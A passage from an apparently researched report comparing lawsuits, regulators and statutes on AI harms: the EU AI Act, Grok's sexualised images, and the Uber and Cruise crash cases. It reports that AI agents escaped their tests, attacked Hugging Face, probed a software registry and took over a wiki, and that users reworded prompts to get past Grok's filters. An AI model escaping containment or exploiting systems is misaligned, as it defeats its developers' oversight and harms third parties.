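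Appeals add further variation. Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. A company estimating its exposure therefore has to guess both the size of the fine and the chance that a court will uphold it.

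### Meta's training data and a common European answer

In 2024 Meta announced that it would train its AI models on what adults in Europe had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. Users could object, but Meta would not ask for consent. The company paused the plan that June after talks with its lead regulator, the Irish authority, which then asked the European board for a general opinion on AI models.

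The board adopted *Opinion 28/2024* that December. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data by querying it. A developer may rely on legitimate interests if it has a lawful and specific purpose, needs the data to achieve it, and doesn't override the rights of the people concerned, taking their reasonable expectations into account. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a company that later deploys it may have to investigate how the developer made it, but the breach need not make later use unlawful if the model is anonymous.

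The opinion gave every authority the same tests, a real improvement on early 2023, but left them to be applied case by case. It does not settle whether someone who posted a holiday photo in 2012 could reasonably expect a company to train a model on it, and two conscientious regulators might well disagree.

Meta revised its plan to include clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to remove identifying details from the data. In April 2025 the Garante publicised the coming start date and told users that they could object, but it did not block the training, although it had blocked ChatGPT. A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia sought a temporary injunction, which the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May 2025. In the court's provisional view, Meta had a legitimate interest, no less intrusive method would have worked as well, and, given the safeguards,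 Meta's interest outweighed those of the people whose data it would use. Meta began training four days after the ruling.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner had opened an urgent procedure against Meta, but after the Cologne ruling dropped it in favour of a common European approach. noyb continued to argue that Meta needed consent. The ruling doesn't settle that question, because the judges decided only whether to stop the training in the meantime.

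Outside the EU, Meta faced regulators with different timetables. Brazil's data protection authority ordered it to stop similar training in July 2024, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it disobeyed, and lifted the order at the end of August after Meta promised better notices and a simpler way to object. In Britain, Meta paused in June and announced in September that it would resume. The British regulator had asked for changes but had not given formal approval. The delay was about two months in Brazil, three in Britain and eleven in the EU. Within the EU, Meta had a single timetable for 27 countries because its European headquarters is in Dublin and the other authorities largely waited for the Irish one.

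## Rules made in advance by legislatures and agencies

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took ChatGPT offline ten days after a data leak, while the EU needed more than five years to propose its AI Act, pass it and start enforcing the part that covers models like the one behind ChatGPT.

### Rulemaking in the United States

A US federal agency can make binding rules only under powers that Congress has given it. It publishes a proposed rule and invites anyone to comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. White House staff review the most important rules before the agency proposes them and again before it adopts them. The agency must answer the significant comments and explain its reasons, and the final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Opponents can then ask a court to strike the rule down because the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or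 reasoned badly. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average.

In September 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring companies that train the largest AI models to report every quarter on their safety tests and security. The proposal implemented an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office in January 2025. The department never adopted the rule.

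Two Supreme Court decisions of June 2024 limited what agencies can do. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In one of the decisions, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency that wants to apply an old statute to AI now has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one. This may also make rules more stable. The Federal Communications Commission adopted net-neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, changing its reading of the same statute each time its majority changed. An appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down the rules in January 2025. Congress can still give an agency explicit discretion, but it has not created an AI regulator with such powers.

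In the other decision, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge-fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury because the charge resembled an old common-law claim. An American agency that wanted a penalty for misleading claims about AI safety would almost certainly have to win it in court, whereas the Garante could fine OpenAI first and defend the fine in court later.

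### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

*Jarkesy* had little effect on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because the agency already had to go to court for civil penalties. The FTC usually cannot get these penalties for a company's first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but it can if the company violates a specific rule or an earlier order. Each violation can then cost the company about $53,000.

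Since 1975 the FTC has had to follow extra steps to make rules about unfair or deceptive practices. It must show that a practice is widespread and allow hearings with some cross-examination. In October 2019 it started work on a rule to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start, and it adopted the rule five years later. In July 2025, days before the rule's main parts were due to take effect, an appeals court struck it down because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The same process took only 21 months for a ban on fake reviews, including those written by AI.

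The FTC has mostly regulated AI developers through orders against single companies. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for five years. These orders bind only the companies they name, though lawyers read them as a guide to what the FTC will tolerate.

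What an agency allows can change with the government. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, a small company, from selling a service that used AI to write customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, saying it unduly burdened AI innovation.

The FTC also demands information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit their use by children. It used its power to study an industry, which does not require suspicion of wrongdoing. A year later it confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The fifty-page demands of 14 October came two weeks later. A demand for documents sets no standard of care, so a developer can only guess from the questions what the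 FTC would consider adequate.

### The EU's AI Act

In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, then the European Parliament and the member governments amend it and agree on a text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the launch of ChatGPT, and its proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the governments added those rules during the negotiations, and the Act became law in 2024.

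A statute can hardly specify how to test a language model, so the Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter said their work took nine months. Their statement was published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site run by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The code appeared in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Developers can sign it or show compliance in another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

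Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

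The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, require safety measures, fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and restrict or recall a model. If OpenAI's revenue stays at $50 billion a year, its maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office says it prefers technical discussions with developers and treats these powers as a fallback.

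The AI Office has used the mildest of its powers, the request for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken out of their tests over the summer, because it judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies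 had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

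The AI Office has few technical staff, though more than a county judge in Florida. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

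The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work and that its drafters never envisaged rogue agents escaping from tests. Bot Mutiny reports that an unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

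The Commission had taken a broader position in September. It told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties for an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". A developer would then owe the EU a risk assessment while still training the model. Under the official's narrower view, the Act starts to matter only after containment has failed, so the AI Office would act after the harm, much as a court does.

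The text of the Act gives each side some support. It excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and the attack on Hugging Face did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape is not such a trial. The Commission's best argument is probably that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell advanced models in Europe, so they already have a duty to maintain a working system for assessing risk, and that the escapes are evidence that the system failed. Only the EU's courts can settle the question, and they will probably have to if the Commission imposes a fine.

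### Which incidents must a developer report?

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

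OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. It did not report a May episode in which its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers revealed that episode and alleged that the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be reading its duty to report narrowly.

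A third case shows how hard it can be to tell whether an incident must be reported. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as a discussion board. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the episode met the definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, no infrastructure failed and property damage was slight. Hennis believed OpenAI had reported it anyway, but Euractiv found ten days later that it had not.

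The definition depends on damage, but the most useful warning about a loss of control may come from an incident that did none. The code of practice partly fills this gap. It sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to fifteen for most other harm, and treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a separate category. Hennis points out that it also requires signatories to reconsider their risk assessments after near misses, which the Act never mentions. But signatories don't have to report near misses. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the reporting duty covered the Hugging Face attack but may not cover the next incident. Detailed guidance would help, but the Commission's 2025 draft dealt with a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

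### California and New York

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first US statute on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments she negotiated removed that ban and brought the text close to California's.

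| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties fall on | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | Much the same group as California |
| Time to report an incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
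| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
| Enforcer | AI Office | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The American penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size, so a fine matters mainly because of the publicity and investigation that come with it.

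SB 53 also sets no minimum level of safety. It holds each developer to the framework it wrote itself, so it has the same weakness as the attorney general's claims about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Developers must now make some commitments, but those commitments can be weak. The statute counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured. That would exclude the break-in at Hugging Face, although the part of the definition covering models that deceive their developers might apply. These limits help to explain why California's suit against OpenAI relies so heavily on nuisance and a much older statute on unfair competition.

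### Delay, repeal and challenge

Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024. It required developers and users of AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to the end of June. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that it violated the First Amendment by forcing the company to change Grok's output. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law denied people equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unequal outcomes while letting them discriminate to increase diversity. In May, before the law took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower one, which drops the duty of care, keeps duties to inform people about automated decisions, and starts in January 2027.

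The EU has postponed some of its rules too. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify the rules. The final text moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. From December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates publication to 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. Companies that prepared on time had by then spent money that those betting on a delay had saved. The omnibus did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare.

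| Rule | First formal proposal | Enforceable from | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | Information requests, no fines |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 at the earliest | Postponed |
| FTC rule on cancelling subscriptions | October 2019 | Never in full | Struck down in July 2025 |
| US reporting rule for large models | September 2024 | Never | Abandoned |
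| Colorado's original AI law | April 2024 | Never | Postponed, challenged and replaced |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | In force |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | Awaiting its start date |

Rules made in advance can be as erratic as lawsuits, and some of the same defences work against them. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two Californian statutes on election deepfakes, one under Section 230 and the other under the First Amendment. But a developer can at least read a statute and see when it takes effect, even if that date later moves, while the outcome of a lawsuit is harder to predict.

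Federal pre-emption is the largest uncertainty for the American statutes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that created the Justice Department's task force against such laws and told officials to withhold some broadband grants from states that had them. An executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself. Congress would have to pass a law, or a court would have to find that the state had violated the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Congress had not passed such a law by November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers, partly because of worries about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys cited by Uuk. Two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, had proposed a federal AI safety board in September, with penalties of up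 to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports. After *Jarkesy*, the board would probably need a court to impose them.

### What lawsuits cannot do

A family cannot sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a state that tries, as California is doing, has to persuade a judge to extend nuisance law to experiments inside a company. A legislature can instead require information about the risk by statute. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. On this point it covers more than the AI Act does on the narrow reading, though its penalties are much smaller.

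An advance rule can also apply before release. The AI Office can demand access to a model and keep it off the European market without first finding an injured user. But neither the AI Act nor the two state statutes require a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, as a drug maker must before selling a new drug. A legal minimum can make a developer spend enough on safety even when it can't afford to pay damages, but a duty to publish a framework isn't that kind of minimum.

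Breaking a rule made in advance can also help private plaintiffs. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, for example, a breach can create a presumption that the product was defective.

Rules that bind all developers can also ease the pressure of competition. If a developer's rivals have to run the same tests, it can wait for the results with less risk of falling behind. A legislature can require every platform to check users' ages, whereas the New Mexico judge could bind only Meta. The effect depends on whom the rule covers. California's duty to publish and follow a safety framework does not apply to a developer with revenue below $500 million, however capable its model is, and such a developer is less likely to be able to pay for the damage from a disaster.

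## One failure under several enforcers: Grok's images and driverless cars

It is hard to tell whether a lawsuit, a regulator's order or a statute works best when each deals with a different failure. Over a few weeks in the winter of 2025–26, xAI's chatbot Grok turned ordinary photographs of real people, some of them children, into sexualised images. This single failure drew nearly all of these responses at once, from enforcers in Europe, Asia and North America. Automated driving allows a looser comparison, because regulators, prosecutors and juries have each dealt with serious crashes that involved a car's software.

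### How the images spread

The fullest official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which applies Canada's privacy law for businesses. Since the spring of 2025, users of X had been able to edit pictures by writing to Grok's public account. That July, xAI switched to a model that kept people's faces more recognisable. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's, and Musk announced the feature around 29 December. Users soon found that harmless-sounding words such as "floss" got past the filters. Images Grok's account made in public threads were also public, so the people pictured, and anyone who knew them, could come across them.

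The usual figures for Grok's output, 3 million sexualised images and 23,000 of children, are estimates by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) explains the method. The group sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 as sexualised and judged that 101 probably showed children in a sexualised way. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone means the number of images of children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls 23,000 a minimum for child sexual abuse material. The estimate doesn't support that, because the true number could be lower and some of the images counted may not meet the legal definition.

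The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act already required the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual reports without assessing Grok, and that in one of them it had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". In its own privacy assessment, xAI considered that someone might use the model to make sexual images for blackmail. It relied on limits for logged-out users, which would push abusers into accounts that xAI could close. According to the Canadian regulator, xAI never considered that large numbers of users might do it at the same time.

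### Who acted, and with what power

The table counts days from 29 December 2025 to each enforcer's first known step, even if that was only a letter.

| Enforcer | Law | Days to first step | Demand | Strongest remedy | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Online Safety Act 2023 | 7 (letter); 14 (investigation) | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal images | Fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; a court can block X | Open, with a narrower scope |
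| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 10 (order to keep documents); 28 (investigation) | Show that X assessed and reduced Grok's risks | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Open |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | National rules on online content | 12 and 13 | Add safeguards | Block on Grok | Both had lifted their blocks by early February |
| California's attorney general | State laws on sexual images and unfair competition | 16 (inquiry); 18 (cease-and-desist letter) | Stop making and spreading the images | Suit for penalties and an injunction | No suit known |
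| Canada's privacy commissioner | Federal privacy law | 17 | Suspend the image tool until its safeguards work | Recommendations only | Found a breach in June; monitoring continues |
| Private plaintiffs in the US | Mainly product liability, nuisance and privacy | 17 | Compensation and an end to the images | Damages and an injunction | Pending |
| Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit, in the Amsterdam District Court | GDPR and Dutch tort law | 37 (demand letter); 87 (injunction) | Stop undressing Dutch residents and making child abuse images | €100,000 a day for each company, up to €10 million each | Won an interim injunction |
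| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | GDPR | 49 | Show that X used Europeans' data lawfully | Corrective order; fine of up to 4% of turnover | No decision known |
| City of Baltimore | Consumer-protection law | 85 | Change the product's design and marketing | Penalties, restitution and an injunction | No ruling known |

Enforcers acted fastest when they didn't have to prove anything first. Ofcom could write a letter, and Indonesia could cut off access and wait. Decisions have taken far longer. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January and, eleven months later, has not issued even provisional findings. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom staff spent February and March testing X and Grok from accounts the regulator controlled.

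In February, Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app, because the Online Safety Act covers what users share with each other and what a search service finds, but generally not what a chatbot makes for one person in private. Whether the Act covers the same image from the same model can therefore depend on where the user typed the request. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, so the app's user may be breaking the law even though Ofcom cannot investigate its maker for generating the image.

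Canada had the opposite problem. Its privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, made detailed findings but had almost no power to enforce them. He concluded in June that both companies had broken the law by using people's pictures without valid consent and for a purpose no reasonable person would accept. He recommended that they suspend the image tool until they could show the safeguards worked. The companies refused, and Dufresne said he had no way to compel them, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. They did promise quarterly reports and outside audits, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

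In the United States, Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, filed the first known suit in New York on 15 January. She sued xAI over sexualised images of herself, arguing that Grok was a defective product and a public nuisance. A week later, 35 attorneys general sent xAI a joint letter. Baltimore sued in March, according to Particle's *Dutch Court Orders Grok to Halt Nonconsensual Nude Images*. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

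### The Amsterdam injunction

Among these cases, the only binding order against xAI itself came from a nonprofit's lawsuit. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, which helps victims of online sexual abuse, sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. Offlimits filed on 19 February and won 35 days later. The court awarded it €2,226.57 in legal costs.

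The two sides agreed that Grok should not make these images but disagreed about whether it still did. On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that it could. On 9 March Offlimits uploaded a photograph of a real man and got back a video of him undressing. In its *Interim Judgement* (2026), the Amsterdam District Court held that this raised reasonable doubt about the safeguards and that the companies had not shown them to work. The court also noted a contradiction between the companies' claim that Grok could not produce child abuse images and their claim that nobody could guarantee complete compliance.

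PPC Land reports that the companies admitted they had not tested prompts that mentioned children's ages, because making such images is illegal even as a test. The court held this against them, which was reasonable given how certain they had claimed to be. But any developer that wants to prove its filters work needs a lawful way to try to break them, and a court order can't provide one.

The injunction covers only people who live in the Netherlands, so it avoids the objection that one judge is regulating the world. But Grok has no information about where the person in a photograph lives, so Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI has to withdraw the function everywhere. That is the winning side's reading, but it is hard to see how xAI could fully comply by blocking only Dutch users, since someone in Texas can upload a picture of someone in Utrecht.

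The penalty is also better designed than most of the fines in earlier cases. It grows with each day of disobedience, so what a company owes depends on what it does next. The court pointed out that the companies would pay nothing if their claims about their safeguards were true. The penalty's weakness is its cap of €10 million per company, reached after 100 days of breach, which limits the total for all three to €30 million under this order. Ofcom's maximum fine for X would be much larger, at least $125 million, based on one estimate that X's advertising revenue was about $1.25 billion in 2025.

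### What came just before each change

| Date | What xAI and X changed | Enforcement just before |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December | Began searching for offending images and removing them | None known |
| 4 January | Tightened filters against sexualised images of children | India's 72-hour notice to X and French ministers' referral to prosecutors, both on 2 January |
| 8–9 January | Made Grok's public account refuse to sexualise identifiable people, and limited image-making there to paying users | Ofcom's letter of 5 January; the Commission's order of 8 January to keep documents |
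| 14 January | Extended the refusals to the rest of Grok | Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, 10 and 11 January; Ofcom's investigation, 12 January; California's inquiry, 14 January |
| 20 January | Further limited images of real people in revealing clothes | Canada's complaints, 15 January; California's cease-and-desist letter, 16 January |
| By June | Stopped free users making images in the standalone app's image section; improved detection of minors | Amsterdam injunction, 26 March; Canada's preliminary findings |
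| By October | Closed a gap in X's age checks for pornography | Ofcom had pointed out the gap |

The dates of the changes come from what the companies told the Canadian regulator and the Amsterdam court, and the two accounts don't match exactly. The sequence can't prove that any single action caused any single change, because several enforcers acted within days of each other, newspapers were publishing new examples daily, and advertisers and app stores were watching. The companies had started work on 28 December, before any enforcer is known to have contacted them.

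The last row has the best evidence of cause and effect. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that Ofcom told X some unverified accounts could still open pornographic posts, and X fixed the problem immediately. Ofcom then dropped that part of the case without making a finding. X thus had a reason to fix the fault quickly, but the fault had little to do with the images that had prompted the investigation.

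The largest improvement probably came in January. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, sampled Grok's images and found that over half of those from around New Year showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was close to 10 per cent. No authority had yet made a finding against xAI, and the strongest measures in force were two national blocks. The changes of 8 January best fit the timing of the drop. They followed a letter from Ofcom and came on the day the European Commission ordered X to keep documents, a step that The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes as preventive. Both the letter and the order implied that fines might follow.

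Early pressure didn't stop Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. On 16 January The Guardian's reporters were still able to make videos that stripped real women down to bikinis and post them on X, and Offlimits made its video in March. X told the Canadian regulator that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but didn't give the starting number. The regulator also criticised the ten days between the companies' first alarm and the main technical changes. At the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimated rate, each of those days meant roughly 270,000 more sexualised images. Delaying the launch for proper testing would have prevented most of them, but each enforcer in the table either lacked the power to require a delay or didn't use it.

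Legislatures have since written specific bans. Minnesota's took effect on 1 August 2026, and companies whose services undress people without consent can face fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI sued three days before it took effect, calling the ban too broad and arguing that less restrictive rules would work. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order, partly because the company had waited almost three months after the bill became law, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Суддя відхиляє прохання xAI заблокувати заборону Міннесоти на додатки для «оголення»*. The ban was still in force in September while the constitutional case continued, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026). The EU's ban on such tools began to apply in December. Vergnolle asks whether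 Europe needed another rule when the Commission has yet to finish its case under the old one. The new rule is at least clearer, because the duty to assess "systemic risks" let X leave Grok out of its reports, and a ban on the function itself would be harder to avoid.

### xAI sues a user

In July 2026 xAI sued a Grok user, a 67-year-old man from South Carolina, in a Texas court. It accuses him of using two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026 to turn everyday photographs of adults and children into sexual images. According to PCW Plus' *Beperelte egyik felhasználóját az xAI a Grokkal készített deepfake-ek miatt*, xAI alleges that Grok refused several of his requests, that he reworded them to get around the refusals, and that he broke its terms of use. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that plaintiffs in other pending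 suits against xAI argue that the company itself is responsible.

xAI has made the same argument as a defendant. It told the Canadian regulator that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, and told the Amsterdam court that it should not pay for the acts of malicious users, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). Neither accepted this. The Canadian regulator answered that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. The Amsterdam court held that they must prevent unlawful output even though other people write the prompts, as Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*. The Chinese judges who jailed the makers of erotic chatbots had reasoned in much the same way.

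A user and a developer can both be liable for one image, so xAI could win in Texas and still lose elsewhere. Suing users may deter a few, but xAI can't sue everyone behind 3 million images, and most of those people couldn't pay much. Changing a filter, by contrast, affects every request. If liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, it should usually fall on the developer, except perhaps when a determined user keeps finding ways around good safeguards.

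The dates in xAI's complaint could also hurt its defence, because they run four weeks past 20 January, when xAI says it had strict safeguards in place worldwide. If Grok made any of the images in those four weeks, a plaintiff could cite the complaint as evidence that the safeguards failed.

### Uber: the driver takes the blame

The same dispute over the person and the product arises in the law on automated cars. On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary, was streaming a television programme on a phone.

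The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it changed the label it discarded its earlier record of her movement. It had no way to recognise a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that the carmaker, Volvo, had installed, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing cause.

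Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a corporation. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber's managers had made their decisions long before the crash, and that distance probably protected them, as it protects a chatbot's developers. The outcome encourages safety drivers to watch the road but gives companies rather little reason to keep a second safety driver in the car.

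Uber also settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, on private terms. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test on the state's roads, though the company had already paused its tests everywhere. It closed its Arizona operation that May, resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh in December and sold its self-driving business two years later.

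### Cruise: the false report

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They played a video of the crash to officials over calls with a poor connection and didn't mention the dragging. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that managers had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that requires companies to report crashes involving automated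 driving.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test in California with a person at the wheel. Two days later, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and it soon recalled all 950 vehicles to correct the software.

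The financial penalties came much later and concerned only the reporting. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission in June 2024 and $1.5 million to the federal safety agency that September. In November federal prosecutors charged Cruise with submitting a false report to influence an investigation and simultaneously signed a deferred prosecution agreement with it. Cruise admitted the offence, paid a $500,000 fine, and promised to cooperate, run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. If it keeps to the terms for three years, the prosecutors will drop the charge.

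The prosecutors didn't have to prove that anyone meant to hurt the pedestrian or that the software was defective, because the false report was itself a crime. The agreement let Cruise avoid a trial and a conviction. But less than a month later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, so for most of its three years the agreement will cover a company that no longer runs driverless taxis.

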